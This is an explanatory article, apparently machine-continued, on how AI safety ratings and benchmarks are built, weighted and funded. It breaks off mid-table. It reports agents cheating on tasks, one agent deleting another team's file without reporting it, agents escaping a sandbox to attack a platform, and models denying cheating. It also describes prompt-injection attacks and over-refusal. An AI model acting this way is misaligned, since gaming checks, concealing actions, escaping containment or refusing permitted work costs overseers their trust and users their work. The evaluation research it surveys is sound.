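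Risk assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Current harms (nine) covers safety test results, privacy, incidents and military use. Safety frameworks (four) covers the company's published rules on which dangers would make it add safeguards or hold a model back. Existential safety (four) covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance (four) includes company structure and whistleblower protection. Information sharing (ten) includes openness about models and lobbying on safety laws.

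| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
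| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese. Mistral, which is French, is new to the index. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta has risen from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C, Z.ai from a D to a D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from a D to an F. The other three kept their grades. Existential safety was already weak in December, when every company got a D or an F for it, according to Fortune (2025).

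Some of these changes may not come from the companies. In 2026, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey.

### A company's grade and a model's behavior

The index rates what companies do, and the behavior of their models is only a small part of the rating. Four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks, or standard tests that researchers run on a model. If reviewers gave every indicator in the current harms domain the same weight, these four would make up about 7% of the overall score.

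A company's grade can therefore differ a lot from its model's test results. On HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford, Alibaba's model scored 0.98 out of 1 and Anthropic's scored 0.96. Z.ai's model had the highest score, 0.94, on another Stanford benchmark, which checks whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. Alibaba and Z.ai still got a D− overall, largely because they have published no safety framework and little about how they look for dangerous abilities.

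The evidence for a single company can cover several models. For xAI, the reviewers saw testing practices for Grok 4.1, customization rules for Grok 4.2 and benchmark scores for Grok 4.3. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

Rating companies still makes sense, because testing a finished model can't reveal whether an employee who reports a danger will lose their job, or whether anyone besides the chief executive can stop a release. But someone choosing a chatbot for a school shouldn't rely on the company's grade, just as a knee patient shouldn't rely on a hospital's overall stars.

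### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute's staff collected company documents, research, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026. They also emailed the companies a survey of about 35 questions in April. They organized this evidence by company in a grading sheet for each domain, which also defined every indicator and briefly described what each letter means. The reviewers then gave each company one letter per domain and could add comments, though not every reviewer graded every domain.

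The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an existential safety indicator counts 2.5 times as much as an information sharing indicator (1/24 of the total versus 1/60).

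But these figures hold only if reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, and the Future of Life Institute deliberately lets them choose the weights. A reviewer could base a governance grade almost entirely on whistleblowing without anyone outside knowing.

This freedom has some value. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far below Anthropic's 5.7, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. Under a formula with fixed weights, the policy's score might have offset that. The disadvantage is that a company can't calculate which improvement would raise its grade, much as hospitals couldn't under Medicare's latent variable model.

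Unlike Medicare's stars, the letters are supposed to follow fixed standards, so all nine companies could get an A. But the standards are loose. A C in risk assessment, for example, means partial testing, uneven quality, little outside input and serious harms mostly under control. A company with excellent tests and no outside input doesn't fit any letter, so each reviewer has to decide which criterion matters most.

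For existential safety, an F can mean either that a company has no credible strategy or that it increases the risk of catastrophe. A reviewer who thinks that building more powerful AI is itself reckless could therefore give every company an F, while another could reasonably give Anthropic a C for its research. Readers can't see how often reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish their spread. A C might mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D.

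The published comments show some disagreement. In governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

The spread matters because some companies are close to a grade boundary. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer raising OpenAI's grade there by a full letter would add 1/42 of a point (about 0.024) to its overall score, just enough for a C+.

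### Recalculating the grades

Anyone can check the averages against the published letters. For Anthropic, the six domain letters give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

but its published score is 2.66. The other eight companies' scores are also higher than their letters imply, by between 0.06 and 0.31 points.

This is probably because the institute rounds down when it converts scores to letters. A domain score of 2.65 would appear as a C+, which counts as only 2.3 in the recalculation. All nine overall grades in the scorecard fit this rule. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is much closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet it gets a C+. However, the text of the full report gives OpenAI a C+, as ordinary rounding would.

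Rounding down also explains how Z.ai can rank 0.01 points above Alibaba, even though Alibaba has the same letters in five domains and a better one in governance. An F covers everything from 0 to just below 0.7, so two companies with an F in the same domain can be more than half a point apart.

The next table shows what would happen under other rules. Ordinary rounding gives each company the letter closest to its published score. Doubling the weight of existential safety gives a new score of

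(6 × published score + existential safety score) ÷ 7

The exact existential safety scores aren't public, but each must be somewhere between the published letter and the next one up. Google DeepMind's new score is therefore between 1.87 and 1.91, which is a C− either way. The other eight companies' new letters don't depend on the hidden score either. In the last column, a company's overall grade can't be higher than its lowest domain grade.

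| Company | Published grade | Ordinary rounding | Existential safety counts double | Limited by worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | **B−** | C+ | **D+** |
| OpenAI | C | **C+** | C | **D+** |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | **C−** | **D** |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | **D** | **F** |
| Z.ai | D− | **D** | D− | **F** |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | **D** | D− | **F** |
| xAI | F | **D−** | F | F |
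| DeepSeek | F | **D−** | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Grades that change are in bold. Doubling the weight of existential safety lowers two grades but does not change the ranking, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap places.

The worst-domain rule lowers six grades. OpenAI ties with Anthropic, and six companies tie at the bottom with an F. Existential safety is every company's worst domain, or tied for worst, so the overall grade under this rule is just the existential safety grade. A milder rule, closer to Medicare's cap for hospitals with poor safety, might limit a company's overall grade to one full letter above its worst domain. Only Meta's grade would then change, from a D+ to a D.

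Rounding to the nearest grade instead of down would change six grades, while doubling the weight of a whole domain changes only two. One company would fail instead of three, and eWeek's headline that no major lab tops a C+ would be wrong. OpenAI's drop since December also looks less dramatic in points. If the institute also rounded down in December, OpenAI had at least 2.30 points then and may have lost as little as 0.02. xAI and DeepSeek had at least 1.0 each, and their scores have clearly fallen.

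The ranking is much more stable than the letter grades. Leaving out the existential safety grade raises Anthropic to a B− and OpenAI to a C+, but the first four companies stay in the same order. So a reader who thinks fears of losing control of AI are overblown would still find the same companies on top.

The order barely changes because companies with good grades in one domain tend to have good grades in the others. Hospital measures rarely agree this well. Companies that take safety seriously may do so in every domain. But the same small panel graded all the domains, often from the same company documents, so a good impression in one could easily carry over to the next. A company that publishes a lot also gives reviewers more to credit in each domain. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using the published grades.

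### Companies that didn't answer

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't complete the survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. They are four of the five lowest-ranked companies. Not completing the survey affected their grades in at least two ways, and probably in a third.

First, answering the survey is one of the ten information sharing indicators. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That would raise xAI's score from 0.65 to 0.72 and its grade from an F to a D−. We don't know how much weight reviewers gave it.

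Second, the institute's staff scored whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gave a 0 wherever they had no information. Google DeepMind hasn't published its policy but described it in the survey, and scored 5.6 on average. Mistral says it has a formal policy but didn't describe it in the survey, and scored 0.5. We can't tell from these two scores which company protects its employees better.

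The staff reused xAI's survey answers from the previous edition, which earned the company an average of 1.0. Z.ai completed the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, and got 0. Leapfrog filled gaps in similar ways, but it told the public that its grade didn't depend on answering the survey. The institute, by contrast, lists participation as an indicator and marks on its scorecard which companies responded.

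The third way is through the reviewers' judgment. In many entries in the grading sheets, staff report only that they found no public information, and each reviewer decides how to weigh that. Z.ai said in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release, while DeepSeek said nothing. Both got an F in risk assessment, so Z.ai got no visible credit there for its honesty, although it may have scored higher within the F range.

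Missing benchmark scores are another problem. Meta's model had none, and the company's D− in current harms rests on other evidence, including a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Google's model scored exactly 0.00 on a HELM Safety test of social bias, but its average of 0.87 excludes that test. Including it would lower the average to 0.70. Mistral's average includes its 0.14 on the same test. A score of exactly zero may well mean that the test malfunctioned, but the grading sheet gives no reason for excluding it.

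Some gaps between companies depend on where they are based. One indicator is whether a company reported its practices under a scheme of the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. But Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content, so the Chinese companies do well on watermarking. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. Reviewers still have to decide how much of a company's record to attribute to where it is based, just as hospital raters have to decide how much to adjust results for patients' poverty.

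### A grader that campaigns

One objection to the index is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issue it grades. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the index next to projects such as a Pro-Human AI Declaration. One information sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Another indicator covers lobbying, and the description of an A in this domain includes advocating stronger safety standards, so a company can lose marks for criticizing a safety bill it sincerely considers badly written.

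The institute defends the grades by noting that outside experts assign them. It says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that its staff searched for evidence in the same way for every company. It also publishes the evidence and the survey answers, so companies and critics can look for mistakes.

This addresses concerns about invented or hidden facts better than concerns about what the index rewards. The institute still picks the indicators and the reviewers. One reviewer runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, and another started a well-known public statement on AI risk. They may grade fairly, but a panel with more skeptics of existential risk might have given higher grades in that domain. The superintelligence statement can't have mattered much to the grades, since Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign it and Z.ai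 got a D for information sharing.

The other common worry is that the index rewards disclosure more than good conduct. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all get their best grade in information sharing. But leaving that domain out would only lower Anthropic to about 2.5 and OpenAI to about 2.2, and the top three would stay in the same order. Poor conduct also lowers grades. xAI got an F in current harms after people reportedly used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

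Bad conduct can still have little effect on a company's overall grade. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, also faces questions about a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed around 120 children. News reports linked Anthropic's technology to the strike, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used it. Reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work but still gave the company the highest grade for current harms. Military use is one of nine indicators in that domain. With equal weights, an F instead of an A on it would lower a company's overall score by only 0.07 points, so someone who cares most about military use has to read the evidence behind the grade.

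### Have the grades changed anything?

The Future of Life Institute wants the index to put companies under "reputational pressure" to meet higher standards. Some practices have improved since the last edition. Meta, for example, published a more detailed safety framework and says it is developing a way for employees to report catastrophic risks anonymously.

It's hard to credit the index for this, because new laws require similar measures. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to give employees an anonymous way to report such dangers. The institute itself links the fuller safety frameworks to upcoming legal deadlines in the US and Europe.

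Other changes went the wrong way despite the grades. The four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, presumably have the most reputation to protect, but all of them weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. xAI got a D in December and did not answer the next survey, possibly because of the grade.

The index may still have had an effect, since companies might have retreated further without it. The institute publishes a grade for every company it rates, so it has no comparison group like the one in the Wisconsin hospital experiment. It could create one by grading companies new to the index privately and publishing those grades one edition later, although with so few companies the result would be only suggestive.

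## Composite safety scores for AI models

Someone choosing a model, rather than judging a company, needs to know how the model itself behaves. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, published a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index, introduced in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), is a single score for how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

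The score combines five tests. Four are Artificial Analysis's own versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

Two years earlier, Stanford researchers had taken a similar approach in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), combining five safety benchmarks and running them on 24 models. They did this because developers who published safety results usually chose a narrow set of tests themselves. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024.

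### Why harmless requests count

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful ones, but it would be useless. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it tempts developers because harmful and harmless requests can look similar. *FORTRESS* (2025) points out that the knowledge needed to make a chemical weapon also helps people protect themselves against one.

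Artificial Analysis tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious.

A composite score depends heavily on how much more weight one component gets than another. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* gives some older models two scores, one for how dangerous their answers to harmful requests are and one for over-refusal. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The table subtracts each score from 100 so that higher is better, then combines the two under three different weightings. The last row is an imaginary model that refuses everything.

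| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Equal weights | Two-thirds on harmful | Three-quarters on harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 | **84.0** |
| o1 | 78.3 | 94.8 | **86.6** | **83.8** | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 98.6 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.0 | 99.9 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 41.4 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |

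OpenAI's o1 scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet unless harmful requests get more than about 69% of the weight. As with hospital ratings, the right weights depend on the user. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about drug overdoses would probably give harmful requests less weight than a company running a homework helper for children.

The last row is more worrying. The model that refuses everything comes last, as it should, when the weights are equal, but it beats two of the four real models when harmful requests get two-thirds of the weight. Adding harmless requests to a test doesn't fully solve the problem if a perfect score on the harmful requests can offset a zero on the harmless ones.

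A designer can prevent this with a harmonic mean, which falls to zero if either part is zero. With refusal rate R, answer rate C and weight w on refusals, it is

score = 1 ÷ (w/R + (1 − w)/C)

The choice of mean also changes which model ranks first. With two-thirds of the weight on harmful requests, the harmonic mean puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.05 points ahead of o1, while the ordinary mean puts it 0.5 points behind. These models are old, and their scores are little guide to those on sale now, but anyone who combines scores for the two kinds of request into one index has to decide how to weight and average them.

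### A broad name for a narrow test

Artificial Analysis deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. With Nvidia and Microsoft, it drew up a list of five risk areas for businesses, and it gives 15 examples of risks in them. The first version of the index covers four of these risks: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves three of the five areas for later: data protection, bias, and human-AI interaction, which includes deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (designs that manipulate people).

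The company's reason is that the right answer in those areas often depends on judgment or context. That is sensible for a first version, because raters can agree that a model shouldn't help build a bomb, but they will disagree about when flattery becomes sycophancy.

Still, models may do worst in the missing areas. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave safe answers an average of 95.7% of the time on misinformation, but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Those models are more than a year old, and the privacy figure may partly reflect a strict definition of "safe", but an index that omits privacy would not show such a gap.

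"Safety Index" is therefore too broad a name, and "Refusal index" would be more accurate. The article acknowledges the score's limits and calls this version a starting point, but many people who see the score in a chart or sales presentation won't read the article, just as few visitors to Leapfrog's pages opened its description of the method.

The index also doesn't match the problem Artificial Analysis uses to introduce it, which is that models have recently caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to beat the test. No user had made a harmful request that the agents should have refused, so a better refusal score would not have helped.

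### How often agents cheat

A second rating from the same week covers this kind of conduct. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking and defending AI models, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. It reports each benchmark separately instead of combining the results into one grade.

Gray Swan's benchmark measures reward hacking, or fooling whatever checks the work instead of doing it. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

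| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be luck, but models ranked next to each other are harder to separate. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly spans the range between GPT-6.2 Sol's rate and Gemini 4 Neon's.

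The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Each scenario counts for 4% of the score, so an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets the same 4% as an agent that cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A company could manage the first agent by not giving it that one kind of task, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

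An agent that gave up on every task would never cheat, so it would have a perfect cheating rate of 0%. Refusal tests have the same flaw unless they include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Readers should want to see how many tasks each agent completed honestly as well as how often it cheated.

### One model, several rankings

The Safety Index and the cheating benchmark can rank the same models differently without either being wrong. For example, an agent could refuse every request for a weapon and still delete a colleague's file. The index should agree more closely with two other Gray Swan benchmarks, which measure how well a model's safeguards resist people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Attackers broke GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards in 1.4% of single attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%.

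Even within the tracker, the models' order changes with the benchmark. No Google model was among the seven that cheated least, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, were the best at resisting indirect prompt injections. In these attacks, an attacker tries to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page.

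The sharpest disagreement concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. On December 3, Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models. It chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, and gave each request to every model five times in an offline sandbox. Kimi complied with 8.4% of the requests, the second-lowest rate, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. But at Gray Swan, Kimi had the second-worst result for prompt injection.

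| Test | What could go wrong | Best result | Worst result | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, dangerous requests | A user asks the agent to do harm | Inkling 2 Small, 3.6% | MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 44.2% | 8.4% |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | An outsider takes over the agent, given 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% | 64.7% |

The results differ partly because Gray Swan tested closed models and Arena didn't. But the two tests also measure different abilities. Kimi is fairly good at recognizing requests it should refuse but bad at noticing when an instruction doesn't come from its user. The second ability matters more for a company that lets an agent read incoming email. Johns Hopkins got conflicting hospital grades for much the same reason.

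Other models do badly on all of Gray Swan's tests. Nvidia's Nemotron was also the easiest of 24 models to break when Gray Swan invited the public to attack them in November. Attacks on Nemotron succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break.

Company grades match these results only roughly. xAI has an F in the AI Safety Index and its Grok 4.7 cheats in half of its runs, while OpenAI and Anthropic are near the top of both lists. But Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the same test, so knowing the developer is little help to a buyer choosing between Gemini models.

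### Filters, prompts and repeated attempts

A model's safety score also depends on the setup in which it was tested. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which can include filters that block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters. The company wants to measure what a determined person could get out of each model, and this method suits that purpose because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. But it doesn't compare the models themselves. A business that runs an open model behind a good filter will be safer than the score suggests.

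Gray Swan cofounder Zico Kolter argues for testing models without filters. He told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open model for its own staff wants to know that reasonable behavior is built in by default.

Benchmarks with the same name can differ too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests, while the HELM Safety version presents the requests directly and uses a different judge. A model could easily pass one and fail the other, and both results would appear as "HarmBench".

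The method of judging responses matters most for agents. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a small version of the benchmark in which a program looks for phrases typical of refusals. This is quick and works well enough for a chatbot, which only produces text. But Arena found that in 29.5% of cases, an agent took some action before finally refusing. A program that checks only the final answer would count those cases as safe.

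The number of attempts can greatly change a result. Kimi's 64.7% is the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections works. If every injection were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 7% chance. A developer could therefore advertise the model as resisting 93% of attacks, while a critic could say it falls to almost two-thirds of attackers with 15 attempts. Both claims would be honest, though the second is closer to the situation of someone whose agent faces new attacks every day.

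Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent, however. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of Arena's runs. If the runs were independent, it would have complied with 95% of the requests at least once in five tries. The real figure was 68.3%, because it refused many requests all five times. A rater therefore has to measure the success rate over repeated attempts and can't calculate it from the rate for single attempts.

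Prompts have a large effect on how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, though four models cheated more after a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and most wouldn't admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

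These rates are far higher than the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models differ, but the tasks probably matter too. Kouremetis's challenges were hard, with the average model honestly solving only 26.1% of them, and an agent that can't find an honest solution has more reason to look for a dishonest one. Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks, so its rates may be a poor guide to how the same agents would behave on tasks beyond their abilities.

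Finally, scores change when the rater updates the method. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, which measures what models can do. The update replaced several benchmarks, mostly with harder ones, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points in the fourth version to 12 in the fifth. The Safety Index will change in the same way when Artificial Analysis adds privacy or deception, so a model's score could drop without the model becoming less safe. For capability, the company now also publishes a Progress Index that keeps one continuous scale. The Safety Index will need something similar before anyone can use it to say whether models are getting safer.

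### Grading against other models or against a fixed line

Raters who turn scores into grades also have to choose what to compare a model with. AILuminate, released in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, mostly uses other models. Its first version sends a chatbot thousands of hidden prompts about 12 kinds of hazard and counts the unsafe answers. It then compares the rate with that of a reference built from openly available models:

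| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference models give unsafe answers 2% of the time, a chatbot with the same rate is graded Good. If MLCommons later switches to reference models with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot's rate is twice the reference rate, and its grade drops to Fair. Like raising the cutoffs for nursing homes, updating the reference models keeps the grades useful as the technology improves, but only the top grade has a fixed meaning.

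EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* grades models on fixed cutoffs instead. A model needs at least 80 for an A, 65 for a B and 50 for a C, and anything lower is a D. Fixed cutoffs can fail to separate models. The models ranked second to sixteenth all have a B, though their scores range from 65 to 79.

A fixed scale would be more useful in units that mean something outside the test. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Readers can see that $300 is not much protection without comparing it to a reference model. The figure will go out of date as attackers get better, and it covers only deliberate misuse.

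### Do safety tests share one underlying factor?

Anyone who wants to set the weights statistically, as Medicare once did, first has to ask whether AI safety tests measure one thing. Even if they do, that thing might be general ability rather than safety.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues ran a large set of models on ordinary capability benchmarks. They gave each model a capability score based on the first principal component of the results, the single pattern that explains the most variation among the models. They then checked how closely the results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

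"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on several benchmarks closely followed capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests whether they can predict people's moral judgments. Scores on others didn't, including tests of social bias and MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behavior in text adventure games. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they know more. The paper warns that developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which it calls safetywashing.

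When a test's scores correlate highly with capability, a buyer learns little from them beyond what a capability ranking already shows. The correlation doesn't make the test worthless, because users benefit if more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods.

The results for 2026 models suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index in October, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Opus cheats in 4.1% of runs, the Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and the open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. The more capable agents cheat less, perhaps because they can more often do the task honestly. But a comparison of three groups is weak evidence, and the newest models also had the newest safety training. Prompt injection results don't follow the same order, since Argon did best, and neither does Kimi's good result at Arena.

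Other figures also point to several factors. Among the models ranked second to seventeenth, the pairwise correlations between three of the component scores that EuroSafeAI averages are 0.47, 0.29 and almost zero. The four real models in the FORTRESS table rank in exactly opposite orders on harmful and harmless requests, so caution with harmful requests seems to make models handle harmless ones worse.

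One result could be mistaken for evidence of a single factor. XSTest mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with truly unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a statistical model fitted to 81 AI models' answers:

p = σ(θ − z)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the AI model's single underlying ability, z is the difficulty of the prompt, and σ turns the difference between θ and z into a probability. For pairs of one right and one wrong answer that weren't used to fit the formula, it gave the right answer a higher p about 90% of the time. Much of that accuracy could come from z alone, because some prompts are easy for nearly every AI model and others are hard, so it may not be strong evidence for a single ability. A fairer test would fit the formula separately to the harmless and the unsafe prompts and check whether the same AI models have the highest θ in both.

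If a rater used a latent variable model on these tests, and the tests move together because capable AI models do well on them, the "safety" score would largely measure capability. A bias test that has little to do with capability would get almost no weight. Over-refusal would be a worse problem, because if models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, as in the FORTRESS table, one of the two measures would get a negative loading. The rater would then penalize models either for answering harmless questions or for refusing dangerous ones.

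Putting old benchmarks on a common scale can also distort a composite score. The AIMS Lab marks both XSTest and HarmBench as saturated, which usually means that the best models all score near the top. Standardizing such a test magnifies the tiny differences that remain, so a difference of a few prompts could count as much as a large gap on a harder test. Fixed weights chosen in public avoid the problems with loadings, but a rater still has to retire benchmarks that no longer separate models.

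### Who funds the raters

Most of the organizations that rate models have some tie to the companies that build them. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, helped Artificial Analysis write the list of risks behind its index. Its other partners include Gray Swan, Scale (which wrote FORTRESS) and several model developers. So the two ratings from that week are less independent than they look, although each company ran its own tests.

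Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the results. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Its cofounder Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models have the four lowest cheating rates. Readers should know about these connections, but they don't show that the results are slanted, and Nvidia's own model came last for prompt injection.

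Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the problem affects the whole field. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, had published an open letter saying that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman replies that many of the member organizations share staff and board members, have former employees of AI companies in senior positions, and grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that puts much of its effort into AI risk. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and it becomes a problem mainly when readers count three ratings from connected organizations as three independent opinions.

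Disclosure can at least show how large an evaluator's financial ties are. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit evaluator got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. More than a third of its revenue therefore came from employees of two companies it may evaluate. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. By comparison, Leapfrog's contracts became public through a lawsuit.

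Outsiders can check only part of the work behind a rating, whoever pays for it. Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to reuse but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. Four of the five tests in the Safety Index began as public benchmarks, which makes them easier to examine and to train for.

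## Models and developers that perform for the test

Even when test items are private, a developer can get a flattering score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a ranking where visitors type a request and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The ranking measures what people like rather than what is safe, but a safety rating that let developers choose which results to publish would have the same weakness.

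The researchers drew on about two million of these votes and audited 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let a few developers test versions privately and withdraw any score they didn't like. Meta privately tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high. Suppose each version's true score is 1,300 and the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is 10 points. The table shows what the best score would be on average.

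| Versions tested | Best score above the true level | Published score |
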